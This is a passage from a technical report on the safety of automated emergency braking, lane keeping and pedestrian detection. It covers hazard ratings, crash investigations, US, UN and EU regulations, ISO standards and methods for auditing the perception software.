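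Sini and Violante wanted to make such ratings depend less on which engineers assign them. They simulated an AEB system in standard test scenarios with a driver who never brakes, and modelled the failure by switching the system off without warning. They used the speed at impact to help set the severity class, and the time left before the collision to help rate controllability. Simulation makes the analysis more repeatable and can make its numbers more objective, but someone still has to choose which failures to include. Sini and Violante analysed only the goal that the car brakes for obstacles, and left out braking for no reason.

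False braking can be just as dangerous. In another invented example, a car at 120 km/h brakes at 8 metres per second squared for a shadow. The car behind is one second, or 33 metres, back, and its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react before braking equally hard. By then the first car is travelling 12 metres per second (43 km/h) slower than the second. That difference remains while both cars brake, and they collide at that closing speed about 3.5 seconds after the first car began braking. A two-second gap would prevent the collision.

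When a car brakes for an obstacle that isn't there, control of the hazard depends mostly on the driver behind. The driver of the braking car can override the brakes by pressing the accelerator, but must first realize that there is no obstacle. Rating the situation as common (E4), the possible injuries as severe (S2) and the hazard as difficult to control (C3) gives ASIL C. Using C2 instead of C3 gives ASIL B. Both ratings are within the SAE range.

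Engineers can make false braking much less harmful by limiting how long it lasts. If the same car brakes for only half a second, it loses 14 km/h, and the car behind closes about 5 metres of the 33-metre gap before its driver reacts. But the same limit would also cut braking short for a real obstacle, unless the system can confirm the obstacle within that half second.

False braking can injure bus passengers even without a collision. Becker and colleagues cite research in which standing passengers lost their balance at an average deceleration of 0.13 g, or about 1.3 metres per second squared. Emergency braking in a car is several times harder. Limiting a bus to gentler braking would protect its passengers but lengthen the distance it needs to stop for a pedestrian, and the bus study acknowledges that in some scenarios the system may be unable to avoid injuring someone. The system could compensate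 by braking earlier, but earlier decisions usually lead to more false activations.

Road user detection appears in the bus study only as part of a system that warns the driver of objects. The analysts rated that system QM, the lowest rating among the nine systems they assessed. The same detector might also supply the AEB system, whose failures are rated as high as ASIL C, so the detector's rating depends on which system acts on its output.

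### Which error deserves the stricter rating?

The published ratings give only limited support to the view that false activations need a stricter rating than failures to act under driver assistance. The reasoning is that a driver can make up for a system that does too little, but has to notice a false activation and counteract it.

| Analysis | Does too little | Does too much |
|---|---|---|
| Lane centring in a car, attentive driver | B | D |
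| Lane keeping in a bus, trained driver | C | C |
| AEB in a bus, trained driver | C (no braking), B (weak braking) | C |
| SAE guidance for car brakes | QM to D | B to C |
| SAE guidance for car steering | B | B |

The ratings for a function's two errors differ clearly only for lane centring in a car. In the bus, both steering errors are rated C, partly because a wide vehicle leaves the driver little room on either side to correct them. For AEB in the bus, failing to brake is rated as strictly as braking unnecessarily.

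The two car entries for steering also differ. Excessive steering is rated D in Becker and colleagues' lane-centring assessment and B in the SAE guidance, a difference of two letters or, by the rule of thumb, a factor of a hundred. This is partly because the guidance concerns the basic steering system. According to the lane-centring assessment, the same hazard can get different ratings in different systems, depending on which controls the driver still has. Even so, comparing ratings from different sources is risky.

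The argument still seems right for steering, where an unwanted movement leaves so little time to react, but for braking it depends on the traffic behind. When nobody supervises lane centring, steering too little rises from ASIL B to D and steering too much stays at D, so the two ratings become equal. In braking, a missed pedestrian goes to D because nobody else in the car can brake. False braking may stay at C, since the people in the cars behind can still react. Missing a pedestrian would then be rated higher than false braking, reversing the order, but this is an inference from the rule and no published rating confirms it.

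Injury counts show the effect better than letter ratings do. Suppose a million cars use the invented detector from the first section, with its three thresholds, and each car meets one real pedestrian emergency a year. Suppose also that an attentive driver handles 99 out of 100 emergencies that the system misses, that every emergency the driver doesn't handle injures someone, and that one false activation in 10,000 injures someone. These rates are also invented.

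| Threshold | Injuries from false braking | Injuries from missed pedestrians, with a driver | Total with a driver | Total without a driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4,000 | 50 | 4,050 | 9,000 |
| 0.5 | 600 | 200 | 800 | 20,600 |
| 0.8 | 30 | 800 | 830 | 80,030 |

The low threshold is by far the worst of the three when there is a driver, and false braking causes nearly all of the resulting injuries. It is the best of the three without a driver, because nobody can step in when the system misses a pedestrian. If false braking were ten times more or less dangerous, the injury totals would change a lot, but the best threshold would still be lower without a driver than with one.

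An AEB system tuned well for an ordinary car would therefore have the wrong threshold in a driverless one. The developer would have to improve the detector as well as lower the threshold, because even the best threshold without a driver results in eleven times as many injured people as the best threshold with one.

### What crash investigations add

Engineers base hazard analyses on what they think drivers will do. Investigations provide evidence of how some drivers and systems behaved, but regulators tend to open them where something has already gone wrong, so they cannot be used to estimate how often a function fails.

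On 21 September 2026, the US road safety regulator NHTSA opened an investigation into Comma.ai, which sells a driver assistance device for existing cars. The device works in more than 325 models, and its software controls the distance to the car ahead and keeps the car centred in its lane. According to the news site Infobae, the case covers five crashes with three deaths and eleven injuries. NHTSA is looking at cars that did not detect or respond to stopped or slow vehicles in their own lane. In one of the fatal crashes, in Louisiana in February 2026, a Toyota hit an empty police car stopped in the left lane with its emergency lights on. Two passengers in the Toyota's back seat died.

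The investigation is preliminary, and NHTSA has not found a defect. Some of the cars, including the Toyota, may have been running versions of the software that other people had modified. Comma.ai requires drivers to be ready to take over at all times, monitors them with a camera, and warns on its website that stationary vehicles in the lane can affect the system's performance.

In these crashes, the system apparently did too little while a person was supposed to be watching. Under driver assistance, that should be the less dangerous kind of failure. Five crashes don't show that supervision usually fails, because we would also need to know how far the other cars drove safely. But they fit the decision to rate Level 2 twice. They also show how the functions combine. If lane centring was working in the Toyota, it was keeping the car on a path towards the police car. The braking in such a system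 comes from adaptive cruise control, which Sini and Violante class as a comfort function that cannot brake strongly enough to guarantee safety.

Avride's robotaxis use automated driving with a human safety monitor in the driver's seat. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of them on 6 May 2026 after 16 crashes, many in Dallas and some in Austin. The Machine Record, a register of such incidents, lists three patterns: changing lanes into other vehicles or their path, failing to slow or stop for slow or stationary vehicles, and hitting objects that partly blocked the lane. One person suffered a minor injury. Avride said its incidents had become steadily less frequent relative to the distance driven.

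In August, Avride recalled 223 vehicles for a software update. The recall covers cars that change lanes, merge or veer without yielding or keeping a safe distance, which matches the first of those patterns. The update's description is less clear about whether it also deals with stationary objects. The monitors did not prevent the 16 crashes, but they may have prevented many others that are not in any register. The low injury count is therefore weak evidence of how the same software would perform with an empty driver's seat.

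The test vehicle that killed a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018 had an operator on board, so a person in the driver's seat does not by itself make a hazard controllable. Anyone claiming a better controllability class than C3 for a monitored test vehicle needs to show that the monitor is watching the road and has enough time to react.

In May 2023, NHTSA began investigating certain Freightliner trucks after complaints of false braking, meaning that they braked without an actual obstacle. Land Line's *NHTSA*, an article in the truckers' trade press, reports 18 complaints and describes the investigation as still active. Some of the trucks came to a complete stop in the travel lane. Truckers have also told US regulators about systems that braked for overpass shadows or for guardrails on bends.

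Eighteen complaints are few, and a complaint about braking does not mean that a crash occurred. But a false activation can leave a lorry stationary in a lane of moving traffic, where other vehicles may fail to detect it, as the cars in the Comma.ai case apparently failed to detect such an obstacle.

Lane keeping has the fewest documented failures of the three functions. In appendices to the 2018 lane-centring assessment, NHTSA published a review that found no recall directly attributable to lane keeping or lane centring, and only 12 relevant complaints from owners. That was eight years ago, when the function was much less common. Such failures are probably also harder to spot, because a car that drifts off the road when the system stops keeping it in lane looks much like a car whose driver fell asleep.

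### The harm that the functions prevent

None of these ratings accounts for the crashes a function prevents. If an AEB system occasionally brakes for a shadow, that false braking gets the same ASIL whether the system saves many people or none. This is reasonable for deciding how carefully to build the system, but it would be a poor basis for deciding whether to build it. Land Line quotes NHTSA's administrator as saying that AEB "prevents countless crashes", but this endorsement is no substitute for a crash rate.

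To compare benefits fairly, researchers would take otherwise similar cars with and without a function and count the crashes it could have influenced. These are rear-end and pedestrian crashes for AEB, and lane-departure crashes for lane keeping. For lane keeping, researchers would also need to know whether the function was switched on. Drivers who find the steering corrections annoying may turn it off, so a weak result could mean either that the function doesn't work or that drivers don't use it.

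If AEB fails silently while a person is driving, the car is about as safe as the same car without AEB, unless the driver has come to rely on it. The harm is therefore limited to losing the benefit of AEB, but this limit does not apply to a driverless car.

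## What do laws and standards require of each function?

Regulators test emergency braking by driving cars at dummies on a track. For lane keeping, they limit how hard the car may steer and how long the driver may let go of the wheel. They have hardly any rules for road user detection itself.

Under the United Nations vehicle regulations, which the EU, the UK, Japan and many other countries apply, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before anyone sells it. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars against federal standards, and the regulator NHTSA can test those cars later. A manufacturer may therefore have sold thousands of illegal cars before one fails a test, which helps to explain why US carmakers dispute the details of tests.

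### How far short of the obstacle must the car stop?

UN Regulation 152 covers AEB in cars and vans. The UN figures here come from its 02 series of amendments. The US standard, FMVSS 127, dates from 2024 and covers cars and light trucks of up to 10,000 pounds (4.5 tonnes).

| | UN Regulation 152 | FMVSS 127 |
|---|---|---|
| Speeds at which AEB must work | 10 to 60 km/h for vehicles, 20 to 60 km/h for pedestrians | 10 to 145 km/h for vehicles, 10 to 73 km/h for pedestrians |
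| Stationary vehicle ahead | No contact up to 40 km/h; at 60 km/h, the car may still hit it at 35 km/h | No contact up to 80 km/h, or 100 km/h if the driver also brakes |
| Pedestrian by day | Same limits as for a vehicle | No contact up to 50 to 65 km/h, depending on the scene |
| Pedestrian at night | No test | No contact up to 55 to 65 km/h, depending on the scene |
| False activation | Manufacturer's evidence, with example scenes | Two track tests |
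| Failed test runs | A few allowed | None allowed |

The UN pedestrian test takes place in daylight. The regulation's only requirement in the dark is that the system must not switch itself off or change its behaviour unreasonably. This is a large gap, because most US pedestrian deaths happen after dark.

The speeds matter more than they may seem to. To stop in front of a stationary obstacle, a car travelling at speed $v$ has to start braking at least

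$$T = \frac{v}{2a} + t_d$$

before the impact, where $a$ is the deceleration and $t_d$ the delay before the brakes bite. With the 8 metres per second squared and 0.3 seconds of the first section, $T$ is 1.0 seconds at 40 km/h and 1.7 seconds at 80 km/h. The time a driver needs to swerve hardly depends on speed. Moving two metres sideways at 5 metres per second squared takes 0.9 seconds at any speed. Above roughly 35 km/h, a system that is to avoid contact by braking alone must therefore begin while the driver could still steer around the obstacle.

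Regulation 152 largely avoids this problem. It allows a car approaching at 60 km/h to hit the obstacle at 35 km/h, so the car needs to start braking only 1.0 seconds before impact, the same as when it approaches at 40 km/h. FMVSS 127 allows no contact, so the system has to trigger braking earlier, when the obstacle is farther away and detection is less certain. Unless the detector improves, that means more false activations.

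NHTSA (2024) refused carmakers' requests to allow contact at up to 10 km/h and to let a car pass if it succeeds in, for example, five runs out of seven. Regulation 152 is more lenient. Examiners run each test twice and may repeat it once after a failure, as long as no more than a tenth of all runs in a category fail.

Both sides have a point about repeat runs. Suppose a car avoids the dummy in 98 per cent of runs and faces 30 different tests (both numbers are invented). If one failed run fails the car, it will pass all 30 tests only 55 per cent of the time, so its manufacturer must build a much better car than the standard seems to require. If each test instead requires five successes in seven runs, the car will pass all 30 more than 99 per cent of the time. But a car that hits the dummy in one run out of ten, which few people would call safe, would also pass each such test 97 per cent of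 the time.

The tests for false activation are much less extensive. In the US tests, the car drives at 80 km/h over a steel plate and between two parked cars, and AEB must not add more than 0.25 g of braking. The UN regulation requires the manufacturer to show that the system avoids braking when the driver would see no danger, and lists scenes such as a guard rail on a bend or a car ahead turning off.

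At its middle threshold, the invented detector from the first section brakes needlessly in 60 of 100,000 harmless scenes. A test with two ordinary harmless scenes would reveal this fault about once in 800 attempts. The official scenes are harder than ordinary ones, because a steel plate reflects radar strongly, but two scenes are still too few to establish a rate. Manufacturers have a reason to lower the threshold, because there are dozens of tests for missed detections and only two for false activations.

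FMVSS 127 also prohibits a control whose only purpose is to turn AEB off, while Regulation 152 permits one. An American driver with an overcautious system would therefore have no dedicated control to turn it off.

### The proposal to wait until 2031

On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed giving carmakers two more years to meet its automatic emergency braking mandate. The main deadline would move from 1 September 2029 to 1 September 2031, and the deadline for small manufacturers from 2030 to 2032, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*.

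NHTSA has proposed extending the automatic emergency braking deadline by two years, but the deadline is still 2029 until the agency issues a final rule. Anyone may comment on the notice of proposed rulemaking, docket NHTSA-2026-2476, for 60 days after its publication in the Federal Register. FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years* and Land Line both reported the new deadline as settled.

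The notice, which Land Line quotes, explains that NHTSA is unsure whether the fleet can comply in time and that carmakers make engineering decisions years before a car goes on sale. Carmakers cannot legally sell a model they cannot certify.

The technical evidence comes from preliminary tests of 2025 models for the New Car Assessment Program (NCAP), NHTSA's rating scheme for car buyers. NHTSA reports that current systems have trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The announcement doesn't give the number of cars, the speeds or the share of failed runs, so readers can't tell how far the typical car falls short of the standard.

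Two years earlier, NHTSA had been confident that carmakers could meet the requirements. In its reply to their petition, it pointed to one 2023 model that could do so without having been designed to, and that cost less than the average car. It also cited tests by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, in which the share of vehicles that avoided a stationary car at 70 km/h in every run rose from 10 per cent for 2023 models to 56 per cent for 2024 models. The carmakers had already argued in the petition that the 2023 car did not avoid contact on every run in the hardest condition. They had also said that the moment when cars began to brake varied by at least 0.15 seconds, in which time a car at 40 km/h travels 1.7 metres.

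The old and new findings are compatible because cars can improve quickly at stopping for a stationary vehicle at 70 km/h and still fail at higher speeds or with a pedestrian in the dark. NHTSA's view of such a gap has changed at least as much. In 2024 it argued that the law allows standards that force manufacturers to develop better technology, so the existing fleet did not have to pass. It now treats the fleet's difficulties as a reason to wait.

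Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary, since the industry already had more than five years and 90 per cent of new cars have some form of AEB. The group finds it confounding that the same government is speeding up the approval of driverless cars, which depend on automatic braking. The two policies don't strictly contradict each other, because a robotaxi can carry more expensive sensors than a family car. But anyone who approves a driverless car has to ask whether it does better in the conditions where the 2025 models failed.

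Nearly all new cars already have AEB, so the dispute is about how well it works. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that 20 manufacturers have kept a voluntary promise to fit AEB to nearly all their vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds. That promise required much lower performance than FMVSS 127 does.

The carmakers want more than extra time. Their association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, challenged the standard in court in January 2025, and the case has been on hold since February 2025, according to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. Just Auto's *New US emergency braking rule practically impossible* reports that carmakers wanted NHTSA to adopt a European standard instead. Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a French translation of a Reuters report, quotes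 the association's head as welcoming the proposal but warning that, without substantial changes, cars with AEB will behave unpredictably and frustrate their drivers. NHTSA has asked for data on false braking and the dangers of unexpected braking, so the requirements themselves may still change, although the campaigners want them left as they are.

The same report gives NHTSA's earlier estimates of at least 360 lives saved and 24,000 injuries prevented a year, at a cost of $354 million a year. On those figures, two years of cars built to the old level would lead to roughly 720 more deaths over time. The real number is probably lower, because many manufacturers will improve their systems anyway. It would be lower still if the carmakers are right about the dangers of erratic braking.

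### Lane keeping, with and without a driver

Three UN regulations deal with lane keeping, and the main difference between them is what they expect of the human.

| UN Regulation | Who drives | What the car must do | What happens with the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79 (steering) | Human | Hold the lane within declared limits | Warning after 15 seconds without hands on the wheel |
| 171 (combined assistance) | Human | Steer and control speed in ways the driver can correct | The car watches for signs that the driver is not paying attention |
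| 157 (automated lane keeping) | System | Hold the lane and avoid crashes | At least 10 seconds to take over |

Regulation 79 covers lane keeping with the driver's hands on the wheel. The manufacturer declares the highest sideways acceleration at which the car can follow a bend, up to 3 metres per second squared, and the car must not cross the lane marking below that value. If the driver lets go, a warning light must come on within 15 seconds and a warning sound within 30, and the function must switch off no more than 30 seconds after the sound starts. At 130 km/h, a car covers 540 metres before the first warning is due and more than two kilometres before the function must switch off. Holding the wheel is also poor evidence that the driver is watching the road. The lower ASIL that Becker and colleagues gave to steering too little depended on an attentive driver, which this rule alone does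 not ensure.

The regulation does more to protect against excessive steering. The driver must be able to override the function with a force of no more than 50 newtons, and the sideways acceleration may increase by no more than 5 metres per second squared each second. In the previous section, a fault that pushed the car sideways at 3 metres per second squared brought its wheel to the line in 0.7 seconds. If the acceleration builds up at the permitted rate instead, the wheel takes about one second to reach the line. A driver who needs 0.7 seconds to react then has some time to correct the steering, provided the software enforces the limit even when it detects the lane incorrectly.

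The EU also requires new cars to have an emergency lane keeping system, which intervenes only when the car is about to leave its lane. In the tests, the car drifts towards the line at up to half a metre a second, and the system must not let it cross the line by more than 30 centimetres. A car heading one degree off course at 130 km/h drifts faster than that. The tests also use clearly visible markings, so they provide little evidence of how the system performs on worn ones.

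Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, applies to Level 2 systems that steer and control speed together. The car must monitor whether the driver is disengaged, including whether they are looking away, and escalate its warnings if they don't respond. Manufacturers must also report on how the system performs after sale and must not overstate its capabilities in advertising. These requirements come much closer to ensuring that the driver is as attentive as the hazard analysis assumed. Later amendments made hands-free driving on motorways possible, which makes the camera that watches the driver even more important.

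Under Regulation 157, the system drives. It covers Level 3 on motorway-like roads without pedestrians or cyclists, at first only up to 60 km/h and now up to 130. The function is called automated lane keeping, but much of the regulation is about not hitting things. If another vehicle cuts in, for example, the car must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision at that moment is more than

$$\frac{v_{rel}}{2 \times 6} + 0.35 \text{ seconds},$$

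where $v_{rel}$ is the difference in speed in metres per second. This is the braking formula from above with a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared and a delay of 0.35 seconds. If the other vehicle is 10 metres per second slower, the threshold is 1.2 seconds. (The other vehicle must also have been visible for a moment before it enters the lane.) Below the threshold, the car must still brake, but a crash does not by itself mean that it failed.

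When the system reaches its limits, it prompts the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond within 10 seconds, the car may begin stopping. This process is far too slow when another vehicle cuts in, so the regulation requires the system itself to avoid collisions. Comparing the legal requirements for lane keeping and collision avoidance therefore makes sense only for driver assistance.

The United States has no counterpart to FMVSS 127 for lane keeping. In 2024, NHTSA decided to add lane keeping assistance and pedestrian AEB to its NCAP ratings from the 2026 model year. NHTSA (2025) then postponed this to the 2027 model year. A poor rating may deter buyers, but manufacturers can still sell the car.

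### No pass mark for the detector

Under these rules, regulators test road user detection almost entirely through how the car behaves. None of the rules sets a maximum rate of missed pedestrians for the detector itself, or a minimum accuracy for telling cyclists from pedestrians.

FMVSS 127 deliberately requires only that the car not touch the test dummy. NHTSA explains that the standard does not prescribe when the brakes must come on or how hard they must work. Engineers can therefore combine a mediocre camera with a good radar, or make up for a late detection with stronger brakes. NHTSA also avoids having to define a correct detection, which is hard to do for a half-hidden pedestrian.

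However, a passed test reveals little about the detector. The dummies have standard shapes and move in standard ways, so stopping for all of them doesn't show how often the car would miss a person in a wheelchair or someone carrying a large box. The result also no longer applies if the manufacturer moves the same detector to a car with weaker brakes.

Regulation 157 comes closest to a requirement for perception. The system must have a forward detection range of at least 46 metres to drive at 60 km/h, and examiners use real targets to check the range the manufacturer declares. The range requirement doesn't limit the error rate, so a detector that has a range of 60 metres but misses one pedestrian in a hundred could satisfy it.

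UN Regulations 151 and 159 require trucks and buses to warn their drivers of cyclists or pedestrians close to the vehicle. These warnings reflect the detector's output almost directly, because there is no braking response to mask its errors. Even so, examiners test the warnings in a few set scenarios and don't measure an error rate.

FMVSS 127 requires the car to detect when dirt on its sensors or a fault has made AEB perform worse than the standard allows, and to warn the driver. The November proposal would add a procedure to check this. A warning is sensible in an ordinary car, but a driverless car would have to slow down or stop.

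### When the system does all the driving

The UN's new rules for automated driving rely mainly on a safety case, because no list of track tests could cover everything a driverless car meets in a city. The UN's vehicle forum adopted the rules on 24 June 2026 as two texts with much the same content. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale. The other text, a global technical regulation, is for countries such as the United States, China and Canada, which belong to a separate agreement and must write such rules into their own law before they apply.

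Regulation 185 was not yet binding at the start of December 2026. A new UN regulation takes effect six months after the UN notifies the member countries, unless more than a fifth of them object. Counting from the adoption date, the earliest possible start is the end of December 2026, but January or February 2027 is more likely. The global technical regulation has no single start date because each country sets its own.

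The authority examines both the safety case for the particular system and the manufacturer's safety management system, which is how the company finds hazards, makes decisions and responds when something goes wrong. After approval, the manufacturer must report dangerous events. If a crash happens that nobody foresaw, the manufacturer should correct the safety case as well as the software.

Regulation 152 prescribes the scene, speed and permitted impact for a pedestrian stepping out from between parked cars. Under Regulation 185, the manufacturer must identify which such scenes occur within the ODD, argue how well the car must cope with them, and provide the evidence. This approach can cover far more real-world conditions than a test with a standard dummy, including darkness, which the UN braking test omits. It also gives the manufacturer a large say in what counts as good enough, and much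 therefore depends on whether the authority has people who can challenge the argument.

The EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles give a figure of one death in ten million hours of operation, as an example rather than a limit. No track test could demonstrate a rate that low, which is a good reason to require a safety argument based on many kinds of evidence.

On 26 June 2026, two days after the UN vote, the US regulator NHTSA proposed changes to its brake standard to accommodate automated vehicles and withdrew a proposal for a federal programme called AV STEP (Crowell & Moring, *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). The programme would have let companies voluntarily submit their automated vehicles to a federal safety review. Without it, NHTSA relies mostly on investigations and recalls after crashes.

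### Faults, blind spots and training data

A safety case needs a method, and most methods come from industry standards. The standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, but an authority will probably ask a manufacturer that does not follow them what it did instead.

ISO 26262 covers only hazards caused by malfunctions. ISO 21448, published in 2022 and usually called SOTIF ("safety of the intended functionality"), covers hazards that come from the limits of a design or from foreseeable misuse. For example, every part may work, but a low sun behind a pedestrian leaves only a dark smear in the image. Engineers look for such triggering conditions and work out whether they could lead to harm. They can then change the design, perhaps by adding a radar, or exclude the condition from the operational design domain (ODD). After that, they test known hazardous scenes and search for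 unknown ones.

The second search is harder. ISO 21448 sorts scenes by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known, with the aim of making the unknown hazardous group small enough to accept. Nobody can count that group directly, so the manufacturer has to set and justify a target, such as a number of kilometres without a certain kind of event. The standard has no equivalent of ASIL, so an ASIL D rating for a braking hazard does not determine how many hours engineers must test in low sun.

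ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers the learned model. (A PAS is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard.) For example, the detector may fail against the low sun because its training images include very few people at dusk. Under the specification, engineers must derive requirements for the model from the hazards of the whole car, then derive requirements for the data from those for the model. They must also check that the images cover the ODD and are labelled correctly, keep test images separate from training images, and monitor the model's performance once customers use it.

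ISO 26262 depends on developers being able to write down what the software should do and check the program against it. ISO/PAS 8800 fills a gap by allowing a statistical claim about a model instead, if an argument connects that claim to the safety of the car. It does not set a pass mark, so two manufacturers can both follow it and tolerate different rates of missed pedestrians, provided that each can explain why its rate is acceptable.

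### How the EU AI Act reaches cars

The text of the EU's AI Act of 2024 partly supports both the accounts that describe AI in cars as "high-risk", with all the duties that this involves, and those that call vehicles exempt.

Article 6(1) of the EU AI Act classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I and the product needs an outside assessment before sale. Section B of that annex includes Regulation 2018/858 on approving motor vehicles and Regulation 2019/2144 on their general safety. A pedestrian detector that triggers the brakes may therefore well be high-risk under this definition.

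But under Article 2(2), most of the Act does not apply to high-risk systems in Section B products. The few articles that still apply do not require a carmaker to do anything about its detector. Articles 107 and 109 instead amend the two vehicle laws so that the European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it adopts certain new technical rules under those laws for AI safety components. These requirements include risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

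The duty therefore falls on the Commission, and "take into account" leaves it a lot of freedom. It could turn the Act's article on data quality into a detailed rule for training images, or conclude that a safety case under Regulation 185 already covers data quality. Until it adopts such rules, a carmaker has to comply only with vehicle law. For the pedestrian detector, that means passing the braking tests with whatever error rate the carmaker has chosen.

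## How can each function be audited?

No regulation limits how many pedestrians a detector may miss. An auditor therefore has to judge whether the error rate a carmaker has chosen is low enough, and whether the carmaker's evidence supports it. What the auditor measures depends on the function.

### Impact speeds, lane departures and missed pedestrians

For collision avoidance, the auditor records whether the car touched the obstacle, how fast it was still going if it did, and when the brakes came on. *Benefit evaluation of V2X-enhanced braking in view obstructed crossing use cases* (2025), a simulation study of cars that receive radio warnings about hidden traffic, scores crashes avoided and crashes made milder separately. The impact speed matters because injuries depend on it so strongly. *HABIT* (2025), a benchmark for encounters with pedestrians in the driving simulator CARLA, takes a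 formula from earlier crash research for the probability of a serious injury:

$$P(v) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,3.164 - 0.288v}},$$

where $v$ is the impact speed in metres per second. At 60 km/h the formula gives 84 per cent. At 35 km/h, the impact that the UN braking test still permits from that speed, it gives 41 per cent. An auditor who only counted contacts would treat both runs as the same failure. (The formula is no use for very gentle contact, since it gives 4 per cent for a car that is standing still.)

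Test runs without a collision are informative too, if the auditor measures how close the car came to one. The usual measure is the time to collision. Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues (2022), in *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving*, explain that it works well when one car follows another but often fails at junctions. Its common form treats road users as points moving at constant speed. Two points on crossing paths rarely reach the same spot at the same instant, and when they don't, the time to collision is infinite, even if the car passes half a metre behind a cyclist. They advise combining several measures at junctions.

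An auditor should ask for the number of false activations per hour or per kilometre of normal driving. *HABIT* instead divides the number of times the car braked without a crossing pedestrian by the total number of times it braked, and that share depends on how often pedestrians are in the car's path. In ordinary driving, the invented detector from the first section, at its middle threshold, has six false activations and about one justified one a year, so the share is 86 per cent. In a simulator where half the scenes contain a pedestrian in the car's path, the same detector's share would be below 0.1 per cent.

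For lane keeping, the basic measure is lateral deviation, the distance between the middle of the car and the middle of the lane. The auditor also counts lane departures and records how far and for how long a wheel was over the line. The average deviation is nearly worthless as a safety measure because rare departures barely change it. If a car leaves its lane once in 1,000 kilometres and travels 50 metres at 1.5 metres off centre, the average rises by less than a tenth of a millimetre.

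On public roads the driver usually corrects the steering before the car crosses the lane line, so the auditor has to count these corrections and the times the function switched itself off, as well as line crossings. To examine lane perception separately, engineers compare the estimated curve with the surveyed position of the line at some distance ahead. A heading error of one degree misplaces the line by 35 centimetres at 20 metres and 87 centimetres at 50 metres.

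Road user detection does not by itself produce vehicle behaviour that an auditor can observe, so the auditor compares the detector's boxes with boxes that people have drawn or a simulator has generated. A common rule accepts a detection if the intersection over union, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together, is at least 0.5. The most important result is recall, the share of real pedestrians that the detector finds. Recall should be reported separately by distance, by how much of the person is hidden, and by class, because a test set usually contains far more pedestrians who are easy to detect than pedestrians who are hard to detect.

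### Good on recordings, bad on the road

Most published detector scores are calculated one recorded image at a time, so they don't show whether a detector keeps missing the same pedestrian. Suppose two detectors each miss 5 per cent of the pedestrians in a set of recordings made at ten images a second. Detector A's misses are scattered, so each lasts a tenth of a second. Detector B finds the same 19 pedestrians in every image and never finds the twentieth. Both get the same score, but a car relying on detector B would not brake for the twentieth pedestrian and could hit them.

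Recordings also don't show how the software's mistakes would affect the car's path. A human driver steered the car during the recording, so if the software misjudges the lane in one image, the next image doesn't change. When the software steers, the same error moves the car, and the camera then records the lane from an angle that may be rare in the training images, which may make the next estimate worse. The steering controller can also smooth out brief errors that score badly on individual images. The auditor can't tell which will happen without letting the software drive, at least in a simulator.

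### The trial audit of a traffic sign classifier

The 50 requirements of Alagarswamy and colleagues cover performance, robustness, explainability, outside monitoring and documentation, but not fairness or privacy. Some requirements apply to the whole vehicle system and others only to its AI part.

Each requirement has four grades, one for each ASIL. The grading follows ISO 26262, where "++" means highly recommended and "+" means recommended. The team translate the third grade, "o", as "not recommended", but in ISO 26262 it means no recommendation either way. An auditor finds the function's ASIL and selects the requirements graded "++" for that level.

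This is useful because ISO/PAS 8800 does not define how a learned system can achieve an ASIL, as CARIAD, Volkswagen's software company, points out. But the grades only determine which checks to carry out, and don't make the pass mark stricter for a braking function than for a dashboard display. The three requirements in the trial are also "++" at all four levels, so the grading would have selected them for any function with an ASIL.

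For each requirement, the team chose the parameters, described the procedure and gave a verdict. They had trained a standard image network on a public set of German traffic signs with 43 classes. The network only classified images that already showed a sign, so if an earlier detector had missed a sign, that would not have counted as an error.

| Requirement | What the team checked | Result | Verdict |
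|---|---|---|---|
| Performance stays within the allowed worst-case error | Accuracy above 90% in simulated heavy rain | About 79% | Fail |
| The same | Accuracy above 90% under a digital attack | About 21% | Fail |
| Training, test and evaluation data are independent | Documentation, code and data sets | Three separate sets, split before training | Pass |
| Explanations of the model's decisions fit the intended design | Heat maps for 60 images per class | Decisions rest on the centre of the image | Pass |

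Chance cannot explain the failure in the rain, because with 2,580 test images it could shift the result by only about 1.6 percentage points. However, whether the network passes depends on the pass mark and the strength of the rain, and the requirement specifies neither. The team chose a 90 per cent pass mark to demonstrate the method, and say that experts would have to justify both choices in a real audit. They also trained the network without artificially altered images, so a production classifier might do much better.

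The attack changed the pixels of the digital image directly. A real attacker would more probably have to alter the sign itself, and the team consider such physical attacks the larger threat.

The pass on data independence leaves open whether all images of the same physical sign were kept in one set. The public data set consists of short sequences, each showing one sign from a moving car, so the three sets can share signs without sharing any images. Shared signs would make the test too easy. Alagarswamy and colleagues warn against this kind of overlap between recordings but do not report checking whether each sequence stayed in one set.

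The pass on explanations is harder to defend. The team required that decisions depend on the figure on the sign, its colour or its shape. They checked this with Grad-CAM, which produces a coarse heat map of the image regions that raised the score of the chosen class. After examining 60 random heat maps for each class, they found that the centre of the image mattered most.

In this data set the sign almost always fills the centre of the image, because the images are cut out around it. A heat map that is red in the middle shows that the network looked at the sign, but not whether it used the figure, the colour or an irrelevant scratch. The same network also misread about four out of five signs under attack, so a plausible heat map doesn't mean a reliable answer. A better test would change the image. Covering the figure should change the network's answer, but replacing the background should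 not. The team mentions that the background's contribution could be measured automatically, which would at least give the auditor a number on which to base a pass or fail decision.

### A complete safety case for a pedestrian detector

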